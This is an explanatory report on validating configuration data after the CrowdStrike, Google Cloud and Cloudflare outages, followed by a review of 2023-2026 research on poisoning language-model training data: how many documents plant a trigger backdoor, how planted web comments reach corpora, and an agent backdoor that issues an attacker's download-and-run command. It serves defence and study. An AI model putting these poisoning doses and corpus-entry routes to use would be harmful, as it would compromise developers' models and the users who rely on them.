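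On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that tested the 21st input. Its validation program passed the rule because the definitions file permitted 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor looked up the 21st entry in a list of 20 and treated the memory past the end of the list as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) stresses that the company protects these files against tampering, but an integrity check would not have helped because this was the file CrowdStrike meant to send.

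Millions of computers crashed, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike released a corrected file 78 minutes later, but computers that crashed at startup could not receive it. IT staff had to start each one in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand, often after looking up that machine's encryption key. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

The validation program failed because it tested the rule against a definitions file that described the sensor incorrectly. CrowdStrike's build tools now compare the number of inputs in that file with the number in the code. The sensor also has a bounds check, which uses the actual length of the list and so works even if the file is wrong again.

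### Google Cloud, June 2025

Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a quota. Ventrata, whose checkout depends on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The release never tested the check, because the code ran only if a policy called for it and no policy did yet. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, an update added a policy with blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code crashed when it tried to use a missing value. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

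Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had turned off the new check everywhere, using a switch its developers had included. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in the largest regions, because the restarting copies of Service Control queried the same database table at once and overloaded it. Google (2025) listed more than 70 Cloud products and ten Workspace products, including Gmail, among the affected services. Google's status page also went down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

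### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. Every five minutes, Cloudflare regenerates a file listing the model's features and sends it to its whole network.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions corrupted the file. The query that builds the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. This had worked because the account running the query could see only one database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers let accounts see the underlying tables in a second database, and the query began to return duplicate rows.

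The program that read the file had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The file with the duplicates contained more than 200. (Prince writes that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120, and does not explain the difference.) The program detected that the number was too high, but the programmer had used a command that stops the program if an operation returns an error. The failed check therefore brought down the software that carried customers' traffic, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages.

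The cause was hard to find because engineers were changing the database in stages. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too. At 14:24 they stopped generating new files, and by 14:30 they had replaced the bad file with an earlier one. The last services recovered at 17:06.

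### Checking types, counts and sizes

Engineers can prevent many such failures by *parsing* data before using it. The program converts the raw text or bytes into an object whose fields all have declared types, and rejects the data if the conversion fails. The rest of the program uses only that object. If Service Control had required a value in every policy field, blank fields would have caused an error at a single, predictable point, where programmers could have decided how to handle it.

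In February 2026, an untyped value caused another outage at Cloudflare. Some customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that it handles traffic for those addresses. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a new clean-up task was supposed to remove ranges that customers no longer wanted at Cloudflare. The task requested the list with a flag called "pending_delete" but gave the flag no value. The server read the flag as text, found it empty, and returned every range as if the flag were missing. The task then began to delete them all.

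The task sent the filter with its query, but the two programs interpreted it differently. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, at first took this for the familiar mistake of forgetting the filter. About 1,100 address ranges, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, disappeared from the internet before an engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. Restoring all of them took until 23:03, more than five hours after the first withdrawals. Cloudflare plans to define the flag's type in a stricter schema.

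Type checks alone can miss bad data. Every duplicate row in the feature file was well formed, and so was every address range that the clean-up task received, but there were too many of them. A consumer should therefore also check the file size, the number of rows, the number of distinct names and the share of entries that have changed since the last version. A task that normally deletes a few ranges should stop and alert somebody if it receives thousands. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for a "circuit breaker" that halts changes if they happen too fast or affect too many customers.

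One fixed limit is seldom enough. Cloudflare's limit of 200 was more than three times the normal number of features, so a file with 120 would have passed. A second limit of, say, 80 could have alerted an engineer and kept the old file in use, while the limit of 200 still protected memory. An even simpler rule, that no feature may appear twice, would have caught the fault in the first bad file.

### Keeping the last good version

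A program that rejects new data needs something else to run on. Cloudflare's engineers restored the old feature file by hand about three hours after the errors began. The software could have kept using the old file if it had loaded each new file alongside it and switched only if the new one passed a check. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its systems now do this where possible, and called the approach "fail stale". For example, if the software cannot read a new bot-detection file, it keeps using the old one.

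How long old data remains useful depends on what it is for. A day-old feature file might miss a few new bots, but a bank using a day-old list of stolen cards would approve payments by thieves. Old versions therefore need an expiry time, and rejecting a new version should trigger an alarm, or a feed could stop for weeks without anyone noticing. A version may also be called "good" only because it has not crashed anything. If a corrupt investigator has been supplying false labels for a month, last week's training file contains them too, so the bank's fraud team should also keep older files and models.

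A rollback also has to undo the whole change. In October 2026, a faulty configuration update slowed uploads to Google's storage service in one US region for 12 and a half hours. Google Cloud reports that the problem returned the next day for almost six hours because engineers had only partly rolled back a related feature.

### Releasing data in stages

Software companies commonly release new code to a few machines first and check for problems before continuing. All three companies have adopted or promised the same approach for data. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines, then to larger groups, and lets customers choose when to receive them. If it had sent the July rule to 1% of customers' computers first, the rule would have crashed tens of thousands of machines instead of millions. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration files gradually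 and reverses the release if the network's health declines.

Releasing data in stages delays it, and Prince writes that the bot-detection file has to go out quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. With three stages ten minutes apart, the last machines would get each file 20 minutes after the first. That delay seems small compared with three hours of errors, but a company fighting an attack in progress may reasonably want a faster route. Google's quota settings need to be the same everywhere almost at once, but Google still promised to copy such data in steps and allow time to validate it.

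Google's case also shows that releasing code in stages does not replace releasing data in stages. The new code had been released to every region without trouble because no data had yet triggered it. Similarly, CrowdStrike's sensor code had been in use for months before the company sent the rule that exposed the bug.

Staged release catches faults that appear within the waiting period. Crashes usually appear in that time, but a model trained on mislabelled payments might get worse slowly, and a backdoor would stay hidden.

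### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes there is no good version of the data to return to. A check that can't run then either *fails open*, letting everything through, or *fails closed*, letting nothing through. Cloudflare's login service failed closed in November 2025, which kept intruders out but also blocked legitimate users who were not already logged in.

Cloudflare's older traffic software, which some customers still used, gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing. The zero meant only that the software had not computed a score, but customers whose rules blocked all low scores turned away real visitors. If the software had left the score blank, each customer could have decided how to handle the missing score.

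For a filter that keeps bots off an ordinary website, failing open usually does less harm. Suppose an online shop has 10,000 visits an hour, 3,000 of them from bots that copy its prices. If the filter fails open for an hour, those bots use some of the shop's bandwidth. If it fails closed, 7,000 people can't get in, and if one in fifty of them would have spent £30, the shop loses £4,200 in sales. Under its new rules, Cloudflare lets traffic through if the filter has neither a new nor an old file. For a login page, failing closed usually does less harm, because an intruder who gets in once may do permanent damage, while most legitimate users can wait an hour.

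A payment limit falls between these cases. Suppose the bank caps what each customer can spend, and its software can't read the table of limits for an hour, during which the bank processes about 6,000 payments. Assume that six of those payments are fraudulent, that each would lose £5,000 if nothing stopped it, and that refusing an honest payment costs the bank £2 in fees and goodwill.

| Response | Fraud losses | Cost of refusals | Total |
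|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every payment | £30,000 | £0 | £30,000 |
| Refuse every payment | £0 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Refuse payments above £100 | £600 | £600 | £1,200 |

The last row assumes that thieves settle for £100 each and that 5% of honest payments exceed £100. The choice between the first two rows depends on the guesses. If thieves took only £1,000 each, allowing everything would cost £6,000 and be better than refusing everything. The low temporary cap is the best option either way, and customers can still buy food and train tickets. The only data it needs is one number, which the programmers can write into the code.

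These calculations assume the failure is accidental. If an attacker can cause it, failing open lets them disable the protection. For example, a criminal who discovered that a malformed merchant name made the fraud classifier unavailable could send one before every theft.

Google has promised that Service Control will fail open in future. Failing open makes sense for quota checks, since the worst result is that some customers exceed their limits for a few hours, but it would be dangerous for permission checks, because strangers could read customers' data. Google's published report does not specify whether the promise covers both.

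In February 2026, a Google safety filter in effect failed closed. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change disrupted the filtering service that supports all its Gemini language models. For 1 hour and 58 minutes, many customers got errors instead of answers. Errors were probably less harmful than unfiltered answers for a public chatbot that people might ask for help with a weapon, but this is less clear for a company that uses the model only to sort invoices.

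### How tolerant a reader should be

Rejecting imperfect data goes against a long tradition in network engineering. The 1980 Internet Protocol specification, edited by Jon Postel, advised programs to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Engineers call this Postel's law or the robustness principle, and they call a program that follows it a tolerant reader.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, criticise the principle but also give the best argument for it. Written specifications are always imperfect, and the advice in the 1980 document directly follows a warning that people might interpret the document differently. Waiting for a perfect specification would have delayed a useful network, and strict receivers would have cut off partners who had made honest mistakes. Some software also can't be updated.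 If a hospital's old scanner writes dates in an odd format and its maker has closed, refusing the dates won't get the scanner fixed.

Thomson and Schinazi argue against tolerance mainly because of its effects over time. If most receivers accept an error, the people who make it never find out, and more of them make it. New programs then have to accept it too, and it becomes part of the protocol. In one case, widely used servers broke off encrypted connections if the opening message ended with an empty field, so the software at the other end had to be changed to avoid sending such messages, although the standard allowed them. If most receivers are strict, a faulty new program fails on its first day and its developer repairs it. Thomson and Schinazi conclude that both habits sustain themselves, so it matters most which one the early programs adopt.

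Thomson and Schinazi also say that software should recover from faulty input without abandoning unrelated work. A strict program in this sense rejects the bad file, reports the error to whoever made it, and carries on with its other tasks. The programs in these outages stopped when they met bad data, so the outages are not evidence against this kind of strictness.

*Language-theoretic security*, an approach that Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed from about 2010, offers a different argument for strictness. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, like the grammatical sentences of a human one. The program should check that the whole input belongs to the language before acting on any of it. The strongest reason is that one program often checks data that another program uses. If the two interpret the data differently, an attacker can write input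 that passes the check but causes harm when it is used. CrowdStrike's validator and sensor interpreted the same data differently by accident.

For very simple formats, a program can prove that two readers accept exactly the same inputs. For context-free grammars, which allow nested structures, no program can do this in every case. Supporters of the approach therefore want formats to be as simple as possible. Every unwritten exception that a tolerant reader makes gives two readers another way to disagree.

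An ambiguous standard can cause failures even when everybody tries to follow it. Cloudflare's post mortem archive describes how a change to its public service for looking up internet addresses accidentally altered the order of records in its answers. Some clients could no longer find websites, and the standards did not make clear whether the order mattered. Clients that accepted records in any order would have kept working, and a clearer standard would have shown whose software needed fixing.

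Opinion on the robustness principle has not settled. *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018), an early draft, had the words "postel was wrong" in its file name. The 2023 version is milder and applies only where people can update their software. It had broad but not unanimous support on the Internet Architecture Board.

The protocol that internet providers use to exchange routes originally required a single malformed message to end the connection between two providers, which would lose every route they had exchanged. Many operators ignored this and discarded only the affected route, and a later standard made that compromise the rule. This kind of tolerance is safer because everybody handles the error in the same defined way.

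The bank's fraud team can do much the same with its weekly file, setting aside malformed rows and training on the rest. But it needs a limit on how many rows it will drop, because if 40% fail, something is wrong with the whole file. Even a small loss can distort the data if the missing rows have something in common. A corrupt investigator, for example, could deliberately misspell the labels on certain cases to keep them out of the training data. The team should therefore count the dropped rows for each investigator and merchant, and send the rows back to the vendor for correction.

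## How many poisoned documents are needed and how many get through, 2024 to 2026

A company that trains a language model on a crawl of the web has no verified originals to compare the pages with, so it has to expect some poison and ask how much would do harm. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data, assuming that clean text dilutes poison. If this assumption is right, an attacker needs ten times as much poison for a model trained on ten times as much text, and the largest models are the hardest to poison.

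### Poison measured as a percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models from scratch on poisoned text and checked whether the damage survived post-training. Their models had between 600 million and 7 billion parameters. Each learned from 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by post-training them on clean data, first on good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. They tried four attacks:

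| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Survived; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring one product or false claim over another | No | Survived |

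The gibberish attack worked about as well at 0.01% poison as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, which is a million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues argued that a poisoning rate of 0.1% is realistic because poisoned Wikipedia text alone could make up about 0.27% of their source corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that corpus, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. But Carlini and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would poison that much of it.

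The experiment also could not separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned documents from that of their number. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a higher percentage always meant a higher number.

### 250 documents at every size

Developers normally train larger models on more text. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes good use of a given amount of computing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed this rule for models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They trained every combination three times with different random numbers, for 72 models in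 total.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The last column of this table gives the number of such documents that an attacker would need for a share of 0.1%:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
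| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is loosely one divided by the probability of a typical token, so a perplexity of 100 means each token had about a 1% chance of coming next. They had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200.

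Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves of the attack's progress. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes start producing gibberish 20% to 25% of the way through training. With 250, the three larger models start at about the halfway point and the smallest at three quarters. In both cases, the gibberish starts after a model has trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. The smallest model's perplexity also rose only about half as much as the others' by the end, so larger models were, if anything, easier to poison with 250 documents.

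The earlier results fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the newer study, the threshold lies between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens.

### Why more clean text did not help

A good trigger almost never appears in clean documents. They therefore contain few if any examples of what should follow it, and training on more of them does little to change the model's response. In an average, by contrast, every honest reading reduces the effect of the malicious ones.

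Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could help the attacker and cancel out some of the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text help to separate the two effects, because they change the amount of text and keep the model the same. In all of these runs, the attack started to work after about the same number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues checked the result on a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and added poisoned text. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended on how many the model had seen. Training updates a model's parameters after each batch of examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made them less effective, perhaps because the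 attack needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a hundredfold increase adds only three or four, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, made more difference than the size of the dataset. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number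 needed from 20 to 90.

Training on clean text after the poison weakens a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, the researchers stopped adding poison once the backdoor worked almost every time, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. In fine-tuning, the backdoor almost disappeared when all the poison came first and up to 100,000 clean examples followed. In a shuffled web corpus, however, some of the poison would arrive near the end of training.

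Clean training can make a backdoor harder to find. Immediately after poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the behaviour too. With further clean training, those strings soon stopped working, while the real trigger kept working for longer.

The researchers studied only simple behaviours, trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be a share about one-fortieth the size of the smallest that worked in their 72 models. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

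### When clean data does dilute poison

A backdoor is only one kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how poison affects a model's general quality, which they measured by its perplexity on clean text. In their training runs the damage followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number. This is surprising, because a standard argument gives an exponent of 2. If the training data is Huber's mixture, (1 − ε)P + εQ, and the training loss changes smoothly with ε, a little poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Training on clean data minimizes the loss on that data, so a small shift in the parameters raises this loss in proportion to the square of the shift. The damage should therefore grow with ε², meaning a tenth of the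 poison should do a hundredth of the damage.

Halder and colleagues exactly solved a simplified model to explain the fractional exponents. In this model, a learner estimates many separate quantities from records in which rare, extreme values carry much of the information. The learner caps each record's influence, as clipping does, at the level that best balances lost information against harm from poison. The outcome depends on the number of clean records per quantity.

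Suppose one record in 1,000 is poisoned, and each poisoned record pulls an estimate towards a point at distance s from the truth. If each quantity has 10,000 clean records, it also gets about 10 poisoned ones, so every estimate is off by about 0.001s and the average squared error is about a millionth of s². If each quantity has only one clean record, about one quantity in 1,000 gets a poisoned record. That record is half of the quantity's data, so the estimate is off by 0.5s. The average squared error across all quantities is then about 0.00025s², which is 250 times larger for the same poisoned share.

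In the theory, damage varies as the poisoned share raised to an exponent that depends on q, a number describing how quickly extreme records become rarer. The exponent is 2 − 2/q when clean data is plentiful and q/(q + 2) when it is sparse. For q = 2 these are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a hundredth if clean data is plentiful, but only to a tenth if it is sparse.

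A trigger resembles the extreme case of sparse data, since no clean record contains it. That would explain why the amount of poison needed can be expressed as a percentage of the training data for loss of general quality and for some attacks on bought training data, but not for a simple backdoor. This explanation goes beyond what Halder and colleagues tested, because they did not measure backdoors and used larger shares of poison than most studies of attacks. They also acknowledge that applying their simplified model to real language models rests on hypotheses.

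### From a comment section to a training corpus

A poisoned document has no effect unless it reaches the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

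= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

They obtained the three figures as follows:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them.
2. They posted nothing on real websites, to avoid doing harm. Instead, they replaced the comments in archived copies with short planted ones and ran a program that open corpora use to extract text from web pages. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
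3. They applied the filters from Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder. Multiplied together, these come to 5.5%.

To get n documents into the corpus, an attacker needs an average of n divided by the inclusion probability attempts, or about 186,000 attempts for 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this number within reach of automated commenting.

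The estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that the attacker picks pages blindly, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments, so only about 6,300 of the 186,000 attempts would land on a page with comments. But in the researchers' breakdown by platform, only 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account, so an attacker with no accounts would need about 820,000 blind attempts. The formula also omits the chance that a spam filter or moderator deletes the comment before the crawler visits. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

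A bigger problem is that the figure of 186,000 combines results for two different kinds of poison. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent English, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and were partly gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor, or that long stretches of gibberish would pass the same filters as often as the comments did.

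The filters removed most of the planted comments, but they judge whole pages and reject most of them for reasons unrelated to poison. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments and 5.5% passed with altered ones, which was not a significant difference. Survival didn't noticeably improve when the researchers had an AI model repeatedly reword the planted text to get past the filters. An attacker can still get more poison through filters of this kind by planting more comments.

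Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. When the researchers did this with GPT-4o mini, random characters after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of documents. Getting 250 gibberish documents through this step as well as the earlier ones would take about 15 million attempts. But claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

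An attacker can pay to have text appear on other people's websites as advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Of those slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. The attack fails if any one of the three probabilities is zero.

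### Planted preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments would influence a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and added text favouring, for example, Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so in 52% to 55% of cases.

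Before post-training, the amount of poison predicted the shift better than the percentage did. These are four of their results, arranged by the number of poisoned tokens:

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

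The same amount of poison shifted the larger model about as much as the smaller one, even though the larger model was trained on eleven times as much clean text. The poison had no trigger, and it concerned a subject that honest web pages also discuss.

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, fine-tuning reduced the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest, although the largest was trained on 20 times as much poisoned data.

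### A harmful action that survived

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a planted behaviour persisted through later training on clean data, more strongly in larger models. The behaviour was typing a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

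In the most successful version, the trigger was a particular company's name in a file path, which a user's own request might contain. The researchers gave the agents about 1,000 such requests, 32 times each. These are the results after all the post-training:

| Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Range across three training runs | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
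| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

The researchers emphasise the 32-try figure because a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times. The last column is the relevant one for a single user making one request. Together, the two measures also show that some requests, and some training runs, were much more vulnerable than others. If every try on the 1.7 billion model had the same 10.9% chance of success, about 97% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 52% did.

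Models trained the same way without poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger, which supports the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. After post-training, poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on another set of tasks without the trigger. On standard tests of general ability, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The researchers did not run the commands, but a language model judged that 98.5% of a sample would have worked.

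Other versions of the attack were much weaker. When the trigger was a rare string inside a message or log that the agent read, the 32-try figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The attack also needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues ran the attack five times with 250 documents, and it failed every time. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of requests in 32 tries.

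Document counts can mislead here, because 2,500 of these documents contain about as much text as 250 of the longer ones in the gibberish experiment. The results with less poison were also erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-try success rate was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three sizes, with one run per size. There are too few runs to show whether a complex behaviour needs a fixed count, a fixed percentage or something in between.

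### Why the two studies disagree

The studies of comments and agents, both from 2026, differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A preference between two companies, with no trigger | A harmful command after a trigger |
| Form of the poison | Questions with answers | Prose that stated a rule |
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
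| Training text | 2.6 to 52 billion tokens, growing with the model | 100 billion tokens for every model |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning on chat and safety data | Fine-tuning (half of it on computer commands and code), preference training and reinforcement learning |

Persistence probably differs mainly because the planted behaviours differ. A question about aircraft makers looks much like the conversations in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning can change how a model answers it. A trigger never appears in clean post-training data, so nothing there corrects the model's response to it. Post-training even strengthened the agent's backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 30.2% of requests after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, because fine-tuning taught it the format for issuing commands.

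Other experiments fit this explanation. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and it removed the backdoor that made them comply with such requests. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoor by training models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer can't do without knowing what the attacker planted.

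The form of the poison mattered too. Hu and colleagues also tried poison that imitated conversations, which is closer to the format of the planted preferences. It succeeded on only 3.2% of requests in the 4-billion-parameter model and on almost none in the smaller ones. So the two studies largely agree about poison in the form of dialogue. But such poison can work, since the gibberish backdoor that survived post-training in 2024 also came from imitated dialogues.

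The amount of poison does not explain the effect of size. In the study of comments, the larger models received more poison, yet their preferences lasted less well. In the study of agents, every model received the same amount of poison, but the smallest read 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. The smaller models were trained for unusually long relative to their size, which may account for some of their apparent resistance. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to, because both effects were weak after post-training near 0.7 billion parameters, where their size ranges overlap. Success in the study of agents rose steeply above that size, where the study of comments has only one model.

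### What stands in an attacker's way

Anthropic argues that the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The evidence supports the view that access to training data is a barrier to complex attacks. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting the 500,000 documents used for the agent backdoor into the data would take about 370 million attempts. Access is a weaker barrier to the gibberish backdoor, even if the true number of attempts is several times 186,000. Some attackers can also avoid these odds by buying a domain on a published list or editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot.

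Better filters could force attackers to make more attempts. A filter that catches 99% of poison multiplies the number needed by 100. If developers told their extraction programs to discard comments, planted comments would be removed just as advertisements are, but the corpus would also lose honest discussions. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can be good enough, since so little poison is needed and theirs reads like ordinary prose. The rewriting test supports this doubt, as it destroyed gibberish but left most of the fluent claims.

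Post-training is an uncertain defence because it removes the behaviours it happens to train against but may leave others. It is unsettled whether model size makes this worse, but Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training more often in larger models.

Anthropic also points out that the defender moves second. An attacker has to choose the poison before training, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. This is an advantage, but the developer must search without knowing the trigger, and ordinary tests did not reveal the agent backdoor. The planted command in that attack also fetched a program from a server the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change the program after the developer had examined the model, another case of the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

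But the attack still depends on the agent issuing a command, whatever the trigger, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. The agent can work in an isolated environment with few permissions, and a person can confirm risky commands. These checks would miss a gibberish backdoor or a planted preference, because neither involves such an action.

Developers could also measure their own exposure. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large training runs at several rates and testing which ones remain in the finished product. A developer that planted 250, 2,500 and 25,000 backdoor documents while training a model with far more than 13 billion parameters would learn whether the fixed count holds at that scale, and whether its own filters and post-training remove the backdoors.

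## Training data bought from annotators, vendors and other models, 2023 to 2026

Post-training can remove some of the poison that a language model picks up from the web, but developers rarely make all of the post-training data themselves. This data includes *instruction data*, which consists of examples of good answers, and *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Developers often use the preference labels to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will like. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

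Developers build instruction datasets by merging existing ones, having language models write the examples, or curating them by hand, according to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026). They also use customer requests. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on requests that people had typed into its website (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Preference labels often come from paid annotators recruited by specialised vendors.

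Suppose the bank buys 10,000 questions and answers about fraud rules to fine-tune the assistant that drafts its case notes. One person spending two minutes on each could read them all in about nine weeks, whereas nobody could read a whole web crawl. The bank can check the facts, format and tone of every answer, but it can't see who wrote an answer, whether that person pasted the question into a chatbot, or what instructions the chatbot was following.

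### Poisoned answers and poisoned preferences

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an open language model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They used ten datasets with about 500 examples each and put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of them. The poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond, the trigger, as positive. They tested the models on 13 other tasks, such as spotting threats and hate speech, using negative texts that mentioned Bond. With enough poisoned examples, the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all of these texts, while their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

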